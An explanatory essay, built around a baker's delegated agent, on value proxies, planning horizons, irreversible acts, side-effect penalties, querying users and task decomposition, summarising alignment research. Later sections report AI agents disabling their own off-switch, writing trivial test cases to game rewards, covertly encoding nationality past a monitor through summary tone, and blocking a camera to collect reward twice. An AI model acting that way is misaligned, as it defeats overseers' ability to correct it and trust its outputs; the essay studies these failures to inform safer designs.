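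In the 90-unit example, every split that uses all 90 units is on the frontier, including the one that gives 88 to profit. The tradeoff proxy 2*p* + *f* + *r* picks this split. An agent using it has the complete list and gives profit double weight, like the agent that reached 10.03, but it ends at 4.48. The only difference is that its proxy lacks the logarithms. In a plain sum, the last hour of free time counts as much as the thirtieth, so the agent keeps trading it for profit until hardly any free time is left.

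So the lesson about lists and weights holds only if the agent also knows that each good becomes more valuable as it runs out. Rough weights did little harm in the table because the agent knew this. Without that knowledge, the complete list guaranteed the baker no more than profit alone would have given her.

Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown only that bad tradeoff proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. Showing that would require a probability for each goal an agent might end up with, which their model doesn't include. Still, the plain sum is not an unusual goal, since giving each good a fixed price is about the simplest way to write down a tradeoff. The agent that valued the baker's fortieth extra hour at €30 used a fixed price of this kind.

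Testing may not reveal the fault either. Cross and colleagues describe an agent that controls two railway switches, with four possible settings. People rate the settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last causes a collision. The agent's ratings match people's exactly for the first three settings, but it rates the collision at 1, so it chooses that setting and crashes the trains.

They prove a similar result for worlds that vary continuously. Suppose an agent passes a test if its valuations differ from people's by more than a small amount in only a small share of cases. However strict the test, some agent will pass it and still rank the worst possible state as the best. The proof adds a very thin spike of value at the worst state, which they call unnatural, but it shows why the *e* in the 2*eH* bound has to be the largest error and not the average. Spot checks on a thousand ordinary decisions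 can help estimate the average error, but an agent that searches hard for the highest score tends to find the cases where its valuations are most wrong.

One result from Cross and colleagues is more encouraging for bounded tasks. If people regard many outcomes as perfect, a goal certain to lead to the worst outcome must differ from their judgement on every perfect outcome and at least one more, so even a fairly loose test would detect it. Dozens of different flour deliveries would suit the baker completely, but no outcome of growth would. Cross and colleagues also recommend designs that search less hard, such as *quantilizers*, which choose at random from the best few per cent of actions instead of always taking the best.

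### Why planning less far ahead can help

How far ahead an agent plans is separate from how long it works without review. An agent could run the bakery for a year without review while planning only about a week ahead. If it and an agent that planned for the whole year both understood the bakery perfectly, the one planning a week ahead would do worse.

In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) show that the order can reverse when agents have to learn how the world works from limited data. They use Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves among states, and each action brings a reward and determines the probability of moving to each state. They score the agent over the true horizon but let it plan over a shorter one.

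A longer planning horizon gives the agent more plans to choose from. If it considers only the immediate reward, a single plan can be best whatever the world is like. As it looks further ahead, nearly any plan could be best, depending on where the actions lead. With little data, an agent choosing among so many plans will often pick one that looks better than it is because of the agent's own errors. Statisticians call this problem overfitting, as when a complicated curve passes through every point of a small sample but predicts the next point badly.

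Jiang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the loss that has two parts. The first comes from short-sightedness and shrinks to zero as the planning horizon approaches the true one. The second comes from errors in the agent's model of the world. It grows at least with the square of the planning horizon but shrinks only with the square root of the amount of data. Planning 100 steps ahead instead of 10 therefore makes the second part at least 100 times as large, and the agent would need at least 10,000 times as much data to offset the increase. The actual loss can be smaller than this bound, but their experiments on 1,000 randomly generated problems with ten states each also showed that the best planning horizon could be shorter than the true one, and that it tended to lengthen as the agent got more data.

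Their main concern is ignorance of the world, whereas Xu and colleagues study ignorance of values, which is closer to the baker's problem. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program watches an expert act and infers what the expert is trying to achieve. Xu and colleagues tested two such methods on four small grid tasks. The expert's true discount factor was 0.99, but both methods copied the expert best when they used a lower one. This held on all four tasks and with every amount of data.

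However, the best horizon did not always get shorter with less data. With very few demonstrations, looking fairly far ahead worked best, because it let the program guess what the expert would do in squares it had never seen her visit. The best horizon was shorter with a moderate number of demonstrations and longer again with many. An agent that has watched the baker for three months might do better to plan the next season than the next decade, but these results don't establish exactly how far ahead the agent should plan. The grids had at most 225 squares, and the expert pursued a fixed goal without making mistakes.

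Watching someone also leaves it unclear how far ahead *she* is planning. If the baker opens on Sundays, she may care little for rest, or she may value it highly and be paying off a loan so that she can stop working at fifty. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies experts who share a goal but look different distances ahead. It shows that when a program doesn't know those distances, more goals fit the same behaviour. If the program assumes the wrong distances, one of the methods studied either finds no goal that fits or may find a wrong goal that still reproduces the behaviour perfectly. In practice, with more than two experts, only a narrow range of distances fitted, which often resolved the ambiguity, but an agent that learns from the baker alone has only one expert.

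A long horizon can also magnify a small confusion between means and ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent passes through an intermediate state on the way to a goal worth *M*, and after reaching the goal must spend a very long time in an ordinary state. Someone mistakenly gives the intermediate state its own reward, worth a twentieth of *M*. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward will then stay in the intermediate state forever, while an agent that planned fewer than about twenty periods ahead would still go on to the goal. Similarly, if the baker's agent valued the size of her savings account even slightly for its own sake, then over a long enough horizon it could always favour delaying her retirement.

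Even so, short-sighted planning can lead to worse decisions. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, considers agents with an accurate model of the world and relates the loss from planning less far ahead to features of the rewards and of how one state leads to another. An agent that never looked past the end of the month would never replace an ageing oven, because the bill is due now and the savings are spread over years.

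### What the models leave out of a bakery

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the robot can always gain a little more profit by giving up a little reputation, but a real bakery needs a good reputation to make any profit. Suppose the baker divides her 90 units among work *w*, free time and reputation *r*, and profit is √(*wr*), so that neither work nor reputation earns much without the other. An agent that maximises profit alone will now put 44.5 units each into work and reputation and leave her 1 unit of free time. By her own values this is worth 7.59, much better than the 4.48 the same goal produced before. The agent protects her reputation because it raises profit, even without knowing that she cares about it, but has no such reason to protect her free time. So the goods that most need to be listed are probably those that don't help to produce the others.

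The guarantee that small steps lead to the best state also depends on there being only one peak. The baker might be content with one shop that she runs herself, and happier still with three shops and a manager, but miserable in the two years between. An agent that took only steps that improved her life would never get her past the first shop. To judge whether the three shops are worth those two years, it would need to know something about how she values a state far from her current one, though only that state and the path to it.

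These models assume that reviews take no time or effort and that the human always knows how much she values each attribute when asked. A real baker may not have time to compare the attributes every week, and she may be unsure how much she values each one when she does. The models also make changes unusually easy to reverse. If the baker finds that profit has reached 60 of the 90 units, she can tell the agent to return 15 units each to her free time and her reputation, whereas a real bakery might never recover its reputation.

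## Mathematical results on stakes, irreversible acts and waiting

When the baker cannot undo what her agent has done, the agent's ignorance of her values can do her much more harm, and it matters when the agent learns about them. Economists worked out the basic mathematics of this problem in the 1970s, using land as their example.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wilderness when nobody yet knows how much preserving it is worth. If people wait, they can still develop the land after learning more, but they can't undo development. Arrow and Fisher called the extra value this gives to preservation *quasi-option value*. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, took the example of a ring road that would destroy public forest around Paris. He showed that planners who replace each uncertain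 benefit with its average will make irreversible decisions too often. Both results hold even if nobody dislikes risk.

### Selling the second shop

Suppose the baker did open a second shop, and her agent now has an offer for it. A sale would bring her €100,000. Keeping the shop is worth €240,000 to her if she is attached to it and −€60,000 if she isn't, since she would be working long hours for a shop she doesn't much want. The agent considers the two equally likely, so keeping the shop is worth €90,000 on average. If the agent has to decide without asking her, it should sell.

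If the agent asks her first, it can keep the shop if she is attached to it (240) and sell if she isn't (100), for an average of 170. Suppose she needs a month to think, and the buyer charges 10 to hold the offer open. Asking still leaves her with an average of 160, which is 60 more than selling without asking.

Now suppose the contract lets her reverse the sale at a cost of 20. The agent can sell at once, and she will find out whether she misses the shop after it is gone. If she does, she takes it back and ends up with 220; otherwise she has the 100. The average is again 160, so asking her in advance adds nothing.

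| Cost of undoing the sale | Sell first, learn later | Ask first | Gain from asking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 160 | 160 | 0 |
| 60 | 140 | 160 | 20 |
| 140 or more | 100 | 160 | 60 |

If undoing the sale costs 140 or more, she gains nothing by undoing it even if she misses the shop, so the sale is effectively irreversible. If undoing it costs less than that, the agent should ask first when asking costs less than the cost of undoing the sale times the probability that she would want to undo it. With even odds, a question that costs 10 is worth asking once undoing the sale costs more than 20. The agent therefore needs to know the relevant values before an irreversible act, but it can often wait to learn them until after an act that costs little to undo. In both cases it needs one fact about one shop, far less than her global value structure.

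High stakes make it worth asking even when the agent is fairly sure of the answer. If the sale is irreversible, asking is worthwhile whenever the agent puts the chance that she is attached to the shop between about 7% and 94%. If the agent were selling an old dough mixer, with the same figures in euros instead of thousands of euros, even a perfect answer would be worth only €70. If the stakes were a tenth of that, the answer would be worth €7, less than the €15 cost of half an hour of her time at €30 an hour.

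### When waiting helps less

Selling first works only if the baker later finds out how she feels about the shop. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that in Arrow and Fisher's problem, information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. If the baker could discover her attachment only by working another season in the shop, selling it would end her chance to learn. The right to undo the sale would then be useless, and selling first would be worth 100 again. The right might also expire before she notices that she misses the shop.

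She could also give the wrong answer when the agent asks in advance. If she judges her own attachment correctly only 80% of the time, asking leaves her with 130 instead of 160, which is still more than the 100 from selling at once.

Waiting has its own disadvantages. Bernanke's rule in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) is to make an irreversible investment only when deferring it would cost more than the information gained by waiting is worth. Doing nothing can be irreversible too, if the buyer leaves for good or the shop's lease renews for ten years. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, points out in discussing cost-benefit analysis that money spent on equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet, may be as hard to recover as a lost natural benefit. Similarly, the baker may not recover her money if she buys a specialised oven to keep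 the second shop going while she thinks.

The case for keeping options open also holds less generally when someone can commit partially, for instance by selling a 30% share of the shop. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the prospect of learning favours flexibility in more cases than economists had recognised, but may not do so when people strongly dislike benefits that vary from one period to the next. A baker who could not bear one lean year might be right to sell now, even though she would know more in a year.

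Most of this work concerns uncertainty about an act's consequences. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) comes closer to the agent's problem, because it derives an option value from uncertainty about what people will want in the future. Under certain conditions, this option value has the same effect as discounting future benefits at a lower rate.

### Penalties for closing off options

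An agent might be able to keep the baker's options open without knowing which of them she would use. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward:

score = task reward − β × penalty

penalty = average over all states *s* of max(R(baseline; *s*) − R(current; *s*), 0)

Here R(*x*; *s*) measures how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *s*. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can eventually reach *s* and 0 if it can't. β sets the strength of the penalty.

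Suppose the business has only four possible states: both shops, the first alone, the second alone, or neither. With both shops, the agent can reach all four states by selling one, both or neither. If it sells the second shop and can't buy it back, it can reach only two, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. If it could buy the shop back, the penalty would be zero. The calculation doesn't use any information about the baker's preferences.

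The baseline is the state with which the agent compares the result of its act, and a poor choice of baseline leads to odd behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues tested several in small grid worlds. An agent that compared everything with the starting state took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, because eating it would have irreversibly changed that state. Another agent compared the world with what would have happened if it had never acted. It rescued a vase from a belt, collected its reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Both faults disappeared when the agent compared each act with doing nothing at that step and projected the effects of both choices forward.

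Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replace states with goals. They give the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its main one, and calculate how well it could pursue each of them after an act. If Q*ᵢ*(*a*) is how well it could do on goal *i* after act *a*, then

score = task reward − λ × Σ|Q*ᵢ*(*a*) − Q*ᵢ*(nothing)| / ΣQ*ᵢ*(nothing)

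The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The auxiliary goals need not include anything the designers care about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random and found that as few as five were enough for cautious behaviour. A random goal can help because a broken machine or a blocked door gets in the way of many different goals, including ones nobody has thought of.

They tested the method in five grid worlds, where an agent could wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person or disable its own off-switch. An agent that planned ahead with a perfect model of the world behaved well in all five, while an ordinary learning agent failed in three. A version of the method without such a model still disabled the off-switch, because it missed the delayed effects of doing so.

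The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from avoiding being switched off, which helps it pursue nearly every goal. But more money, staff and customers would also help with nearly every goal, so an agent with this penalty might do little to grow a bakery. With a weaker penalty, it might do things the baker would have wanted it to check first. In the grid worlds, agents with λ above 1 never finished their tasks by reaching the goal.

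Both methods also need more knowledge than appears in their formulas. The grid worlds were completely described. If the description of the bakery leaves out the baker's back, the penalty does not directly protect it, just as a proxy did not directly protect the attributes it omitted. Krakovna and colleagues note that people value some states much more than others, and suggest adding weights, perhaps learned from human feedback. Those weights would require some of the knowledge of values that the penalty was supposed to replace. The penalty also cannot show whether the baker wants the option it preserves. An agent that left the second shop unsold forever would give her 90 on average, less than if it had simply sold the shop.

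*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a later method that adjusts λ during use instead of fixing it in advance, and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This could suit an agent that answers hundreds of customer complaints. It is less reassuring for the sale of a shop, because the baker may sell only one in her life, and a good average over many decisions would not get her shop back.

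### Choosing a few good questions

A penalty makes the agent cautious about everything. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh instead have the agent ask about particular side effects. It divides the features of the world into *free* features, which it knows it may change, *locked* features, which it knows it must not change, and *unknown* features. It treats unknown features as locked until the user answers. The locked list therefore works rather like the legal lists of acts that need a principal's express consent.

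The agent then looks for the unknown features that matter to its plans. In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch across a room containing carpets, boxes and doors. If no sensible route goes near a certain box, the robot has no reason to ask about it. The agent chooses a limited number, *k*, of the remaining features to ask about at once. For each possible set of *k* questions, it calculates the most it could lose, across all the answers the user might give, compared with asking the best alternative set. It asks the set for which this worst-case loss, called *maximum regret*, is smallest.

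Suppose the baker's agent may ask about two things. Opening on Sundays with frozen dough would bring in €12,500 a year, opening on Sundays with fresh dough €12,000, and a supermarket contract €9,000. The agent can carry out only one plan, and doing nothing brings in €0.

| The agent asks about | Worst case | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| Sundays and frozen dough | She refuses Sundays but would accept the contract | 9 |
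| Sundays and the contract | She would accept both Sundays and frozen dough | 0.5 |
| Frozen dough and the contract | She refuses the contract but would accept the other two | 12.5 |

An agent that asked only about its favourite plan would choose the first pair, but the second is much better because frozen dough adds little and the contract gives the agent a fallback.

Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials on a six-by-six grid with ten carpets. Their method found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, with less computation. Its advantage over random questions and a simpler greedy method was largest when many features mattered and the robot could ask about only a few. They also tried doors that the robot could close behind it. The robot preferred to ask about a carpet rather than about leaving a door open, because closing the door took only one extra step. As with the shop,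 the robot could save its questions for effects that were harder to undo.

In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), the same researchers extended the work to agents that start without a safe plan. The agent tries to find one, or prove that none exists, by asking as few questions as possible on average.

With these methods, the agent still asks only whether it may change something. The baker might give up her Sundays for €12,000 a year but not for €2,000, so her permission may depend on how much she gets in return, which the labels "free" and "locked" don't record. The agent must also know that a side effect is possible before it can ask about it. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) deals with agents that lack this knowledge, and proposes that they learn from users' feedback or that people change the environment to reduce the harm.

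### Gathering resources first

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano considers humanity as a whole and examines a version of his idea that an agent could gather resources first and let its user decide later what they are for. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would capture about as much *flexible influence*, which people could later use for whatever they turned out to want. If the assumption holds, people's AIs would not need to learn what people ultimately value before they could keep up with AIs that pursue fixed goals.

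Dai replied that this would be a sensible aim only if flexible influence gets people most of what they really want and the assumption is not too hard to make true. He said the first condition may fail when acting quickly matters. He also thought that people, himself included, had confused the claim that humans could capture influence with the stronger claim that doing so would lead to a good outcome. Christiano said he had meant the assumption as something to accept for the sake of an argument.

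Dai's first condition fails for parts of the baker's life. Suppose Sunday opening earns her €300 a week, and her son is eight. By the time he is eighteen, she has €156,000 more and has missed 520 Sundays with him. She can use the money to take later Sundays off, but she can't recover the ones she missed while he was growing up. Money also may not repair her back or win back the trust of an employee whom the agent treated badly. A rival AI that pursued only money would not have this problem, because it wouldn't need to keep anyone healthy enough to enjoy the money.

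The agent can recognise many of these options that will disappear without asking her, since children grow up in every family, and it can save its questions for those options. But it needs to learn how much money would make up for losing a Sunday before it starts opening on Sundays.

Leaving the baker in control also takes judgment because, as Christiano noted, a user may be unable to tell whether she is in control. If the agent has spread the baker's money across twelve companies whose accounts she can't follow, she still owns all of it but may not know how to redirect it.

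### Seventy small changes to the second shop

An agent can also close off an option without doing anything that looks irreversible. Suppose it winds down the second shop by moving a baker to the first shop, ending a supplier's contract, shortening the opening hours, and so on. Each step saves some money and would cost €2,000 to undo.

Each step costs 2 to undo, and if there is an even chance that the baker would want it undone, the expected cost is 1. Getting a considered answer from her costs 10, so an agent that judges each step separately never asks. After 70 steps, restoring the shop would cost 140. If winding it down has freed the same 100 that a sale would have brought, she no longer gains by restoring it, even if she was attached to it. An agent that added up the costs would have asked at the eleventh step, when the total cost of undoing the steps passed 20 and the expected cost therefore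 passed 10.

Penalties that compare each act with doing nothing at that moment can miss the same pattern. The agent may receive a small penalty at every step, but each change becomes part of the baseline for the next, so the agent never compares the shop with how it was at the start. Making that comparison would reveal the whole change, but it would also bring back the problem with the sushi and might give the agent a reason to stop an employee from retiring.

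The agent can avoid this problem by keeping a running total of how hard its own acts would be to undo, but it has to update the total because that difficulty can change over time. A baker who moved to the first shop last week will probably move back if the agent asks. After a year, he may have rented a flat near the shop, which would make moving back harder.

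## Whether dividing a goal into small tasks removes the value judgments

The baker could split "grow my business" among several agents. One could buy ingredients, another could run the advertising and a third could plan the shifts, and each job would be almost as bounded as the flour order. No agent would have to weigh her Sundays against her profits, but someone would still have to choose the jobs and decide how much each agent may spend. Economists in the 1950s asked a similar question about how a household can divide its income among food, clothing and housing and then shop for each separately.

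### When an agent can ignore everything outside its budget

*The Empirical Implications of a Utility Tree* (Strotz, 1957) describes a household that budgets in two stages. The household first divides its income among branches such as food and clothing, then spends each branch's share on the goods in that branch without looking at what it buys in the others.

The second stage works if preferences are *weakly separable*. This means that the rate at which the household would trade one good for another within a branch doesn't depend on the amount of anything outside it. In symbols,

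U = F(f₁(food), f₂(clothing), f₃(housing)),

where each *f* depends only on the goods in its own branch, and F combines the results. Blackorby, Primont and Russell (1975), in *Budgeting, Decentralization, and Aggregation*, report that this condition is both necessary and sufficient. If it holds, a shopper who knows the food budget, the price of each food and the household's tastes in food can spend the budget perfectly. If it fails, she will sometimes need to know about the coats or the rent as well.

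Suppose the baker's ingredients agent has €3,000 a month and must choose a mix of butter and margarine. The best mix probably doesn't depend on whether the advertising agent buys leaflets or a radio spot. More advertising may bring in more customers and justify a bigger ingredients budget, but weak separability allows for that because it concerns only the mix within a given budget. Weak separability would fail if the leaflets promised all-butter croissants, since butter would then be worth more compared with margarine.

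### Deciding how big each budget should be

According to Blackorby and colleagues, the economist Lawrence Lau pointed out that Strotz's description combines two problems, setting a budget for each branch and spending it. An agent that knows about ingredients can spend €3,000 on them well, but someone must compare ingredients with everything else to arrive at that figure. Lau showed that, under standard assumptions, a rule always exists that gives the right budgets from the full list of prices and total income. This is little help in practice, because finding the rule may mean solving the whole problem at once. It would be more useful if the baker could divide her money using one summary price for each branch, such as "the price of ingredients".

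Gorman (1959), in *Separable Utility and Aggregation*, worked out when this is possible for weakly separable preferences. One case is when preferences within each branch are *homothetic*, meaning that the proportions of goods stay the same however large the branch's budget is. Suppose instead that the baker would spend a small ingredients budget almost entirely on flour, but a large one mostly on butter. A rise in the price of butter would then raise her ingredient costs much more if her budget were large. She couldn't work out "the price of ingredients" until she knew how much she was going to spend on them.

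In the other case, the total value is the sum of the branches' values, and each branch's value is an increasing function of its budget divided by a price index, plus a term that depends only on relative prices within the branch. That term is the same whatever the budget, so it can't affect how she should divide her money.

*Homothetic Separability and Consumer Budgeting* (Blackorby, Nissen and colleagues, 1970) constructs a procedure for working out the budget for each branch and shows that it is consistent only if utility separates into homothetic parts. Real preferences are unlikely to meet this condition exactly. *Weak separability and the estimation of elasticities in multistage demand systems* (Edgerton, 1997) reports that budgeting in stages is at least roughly justified only if preferences are weakly separable and price indices vary little with how well off the household is. So an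 agent can often spend a branch's budget knowing only the preferences within that branch, but whoever sets the budget has to know how the branches compare over the whole range of budget sizes under consideration.

### Thirty units of resources, or a price for each one

In the earlier example with 90 units of resources, the best split gave 30 each to profit, free time and reputation. A subagent told to make as much profit as it can from its 30 units doesn't need to know anything about free time. If the baker cared twice as much about free time, the best split would give free time 45 units and the subagent 22.5, but the subagent's instructions would stay the same. Whoever set its budget would already have taken into account how much she values her free time.

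A deduction for each unit taken could have the same effect as a budget. At the best split, one more unit of any of the three goods would add 1/30 to the total value, so the subagent could take as many units as it liked, with 1/30 deducted from its score for each. The last of *p* units of profit is worth about 1/*p*, so the subagent would stop at 30. But if it mistakenly valued every unit of profit at 1/20, it would take all the units it could get, because 1/20 is more than the deduction. With a budget of 30 units, the same mistake would do no harm.

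A price works better than a limit on hours when an unusually good opportunity arises. In the earlier example, *h* extra hours a week cost the baker 30*h* + 1.5*h*² euros, so her marginal cost at five extra hours is €45 an hour. Suppose one agent may use up to five of her extra hours each week, while another may use any number but must count each one as costing €45. Both can accept part of the work on offer.

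| Work on offer | Agent with a limit of five hours | Agent charged €45 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours at €80 | She gains €212.50 | She gains €350 |
| 40 hours at €50 | She gains €62.50 | She loses €1,600 |

The limit alone makes her turn down half of a well-paid week, and the price alone lets the agent fill her week with work that isn't worth it. A price of €45 combined with a limit of 12 hours would gain her €350 in the first case and €24 in the second. Someone must know roughly how her rate rises over the first dozen hours to choose those two numbers, but the agent can follow them without knowing this.

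### Opening an hour earlier

Budgets work less well when one decision affects two branches. Suppose a sales agent has €500 a month. It could spend this on advertising that would bring in €600, or on opening an hour earlier, which would bring in €700. It chooses to open earlier. But the baker then loses 25 hours of sleep a month, so advertising would have been better if she values an hour of sleep at more than €4.

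How much she values that hour depends on how much she already sleeps. The rate at which she would trade advertising for earlier opening therefore depends on something outside the sales branch, so weak separability fails. Changing the sales budget wouldn't help, because the agent would still compare the two options without counting her sleep. Someone who knows about both sales and sleep has to forbid the earlier opening or charge the agent for each lost hour.

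Blackorby and colleagues describe a household with the same difficulty. Clothes and housing both provide warmth, and a dinner out is both food and recreation. Nobody can work out a price for warmth that would divide the budget properly, because housing provides warmth without being used up and is also valuable in itself. Some division is still possible, since a person buying clothes can choose well if she also knows the prices and spending for the other branches of the budget that help keep the household warm. This solution assumes that choices within a branch affect other branches only through the branch's total. The bakery doesn't fit this assumption, because opening earlier means less sleep and advertising doesn't, even when they raise sales equally.

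### Dividing questions and buying services

Several proposals for advanced AI also rely on dividing work. Christiano's *iterated amplification* starts with a person who splits a hard question into easier ones, gives them to AI assistants and combines their answers. Developers train a new assistant to imitate what the person and the assistants did together, and the person then uses copies of the new assistant to answer harder questions. *Factored cognition* is the related hypothesis that workers who each see only a small piece of a problem can solve it together, even if none could solve it alone.

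In this scheme, the person chooses the subquestions and decides when she has enough answers. If she is asked whether the bakery should open on Sundays, she could have one assistant estimate sales and another estimate wages. She would also have to ask how much the owner would mind. That question might be divided further, into how much the owner would mind missing lunches with her son and being tired on Monday, but the owner may not decide how much a Sunday is worth to her by adding these up. The value judgment is partly in the answers and partly in how the person combines them, and the next assistant learns to imitate both.

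The engineer Eric Drexler suggested that advanced AI could consist of many systems that each perform bounded tasks, which he called *comprehensive AI services*, instead of a single agent with long-range goals. The baker might buy bookkeeping from one service and a set of expansion plans to choose from from another. She would set the subgoals and limits in her orders, and each service would stop once it had delivered. She would still make the value judgments unless she ordered a service that hires and directs other services for her. That service would have the same open-ended mandate as a single agent.

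### An overseer's approval for every step

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use division in training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns actions that lead to a high total reward, including reward many steps later. It may therefore learn a plan in which every step looks harmless but the steps together cheat the reward. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains the agent to maximise the reward for the current step alone:

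reward for the step = immediate reward + overseer's approval.

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. The agent can still learn to take steps that help a year from now, if the overseer can foresee that they will. Farquhar and colleagues note that Christiano had a similar target in mind when he proposed *approval-directed agents* in 2014.

In the first of three experiments with MONA, an AI model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The reward for the test cases depended on whether they were correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial test cases that a bad program could pass. With MONA, it earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. MONA added no reward for coverage at either step,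 but it took away the model's reason to make the test cases easy.

In the second setting, the model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected each applicant from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while whether the applicant's cash flow was positive or negative predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality without a monitor detecting it, by describing the same finances more or less favourably depending on the applicant's nationality. With MONA, changing the nationality on an application did not affect the model's decisions, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information.

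The cheating returned when Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on results. They let a fixed copy of the model decide each loan and used the outcome to score the summary. The model learned to pass nationality to the copy through the summary's tone. So an overseer who waited for the bakery's accounts and then approved whatever had raised profits would lose much of the protection. The overseer has to judge a lease before anyone knows how it turns out, which means weighing the expected profit against the owner's hours and the risk to her house.

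In the third setting, a grid world, an agent could block a camera to collect its reward twice. It learned to do this when it planned further ahead, but not when trained with MONA. Even when the researchers made the approval much less accurate, they could find a planning length that let the agent do the task well without cheating.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that contains nothing but the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend making each step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately. A month of Sunday opening might be such a unit, but a lease can't be signed in parts as a trial. The researchers also expect MONA to miss some excellent plans that humans wouldn't understand in advance, and they think it is probably unnecessary for current systems.

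### Splitting the work until someone can check each part

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes rules for how far to divide a task. Under "contract-first decomposition", a delegator, who may be a person or an AI, hands over a task only if someone can verify the result precisely. If the result is too subjective, costly or complex to check, the delegator keeps splitting the task until the available checks can verify each part. The contract for each part sets its limits, and the part ends when its result passes the check.

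"Deliver 2,000 leaflets by Friday" can be checked in a way that "promote the bakery" can't. But replacing the goal with that task doesn't settle whether the bakery should spend its money on leaflets or a new sign, or whether promotion should come before a day off. A delegator who keeps dividing the goal until every part is checkable could make all of those choices along the way. Tomašev and colleagues don't claim that division removes these choices. For highly subjective tasks, they expect a human to specify values and give repeated feedback, and they say the delegator must balance cost, speed, quality, privacy and risk. They also allow for "open-ended delegation", in which the agent receiving the work may choose subgoals itself. That agent then makes some of the value judgments.

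In a working system, this can happen as soon as the user sends her request. *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a *harness*, software that organises an AI model's work on a long task. The model divides the request into one to six subtasks and carries them out in order. The harness's settings limit the whole task to two hours and each subtask to three attempts. The model then combines the results, and a verifier compares them with the original request and can send them back for repair up to three times.

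The model can search the web, run code, edit files and work with images, but it has no tool for asking the user a question. If the baker typed "grow my business", the model would have to choose the subgoals, and therefore what to put first, without consulting her. The planning instructions require each subtask to have a title, a description and a list of its dependencies on other subtasks, but not a list of what it must leave alone.

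Zheng and colleagues tested versions of the system on 104 everyday tasks. An AI judge scored the results from 0 to 1 against detailed criteria.

| Version | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No division into subtasks, no final check | 0.771 | 27.6 minutes |
| Division only | 0.804 | 38.1 minutes |
| Final check only | 0.804 | 29.7 minutes |
| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 minutes |

Dividing the goal into small tasks helped about as much as a final check but took longer. Using both raised the score by only 0.017 over using either alone, which is equivalent to fewer than two additional perfect scores across the 104 tasks. On some tasks, the simpler versions did better than the full one.

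The criteria mostly concern whether the agent did what the request and its attachments called for, so the scores suggest that dividing a goal into small tasks helps an agent keep track of stated requirements. The scores are weak evidence about whether it makes tradeoffs the user would accept. The verifier has the same limitation. It is instructed to reject work if the main files are missing or wrong, or if nothing in them meets a critical requirement, but not to look for harm to something the user never mentioned.

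### Three numbers the baker can check

Even so, division can turn many scattered value judgments into a few that a person can inspect. An agent running the whole bakery might make hundreds of choices a month that each trade a little of the owner's time for money, and she would probably never find out what rate it was using. If it must first present a plan with limits of five extra working hours a week, €10,000 of borrowing and €500 a month for advertising, she can spend ten minutes on those three numbers and change any she dislikes. They need not be exact, since in the 90-unit example a budget of 45 units for profit instead of 30 left her only 0.17 worse off.

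The limits also protect her when an agent misjudges what she wants. Tomašev and colleagues recommend that an agent delegating part of its work pass on only the permissions needed for that part. The advertising agent could then hire a designer but couldn't let the designer borrow money. Reviewing only a few decisions helps too, because people who receive too many approval requests may start to approve them without much thought.

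### Ten projects that each pay for themselves

The main weakness of dividing a goal into small tasks is that the tasks can together affect something that no agent is responsible for. Suppose ten agents each propose a project that takes two hours of the baker's week and earns €80. Each agent correctly calculates that two extra hours would cost her €66, so its project would leave her €14 better off. If she accepts all ten, she works 20 extra hours, which cost her €1,200 and earn her €800. She would do best to accept only two. The agents' proposals don't add up because each agent assumed that the other nine projects wouldn't happen.

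A limit on her total hours would solve this, and she would probably think of setting one. Limits are harder to set for things nobody has listed. Suppose the purchasing agent switches to frozen dough, the shift planner saves wages by having people work alone, and the sales agent replaces the changing specials with a fixed menu. All three save money and stay within their budgets. Then the head baker, who liked making dough, working with other people and inventing new loaves, resigns. Every subtask would pass its own check. Comparing the overall result with the goal "grow my business" might not reveal the problem either, at least until sales fell.

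This loss would be harder to foresee if a supervising agent saw only summaries of what its subagents did. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, point out that a supervising agent chooses how to split the task and how to combine the results, while its subagents may have information it never sees. Tomašev and colleagues describe a deliberate version of the problem, in which someone splits a harmful project into harmless-looking parts and the harm appears only when the results are combined.

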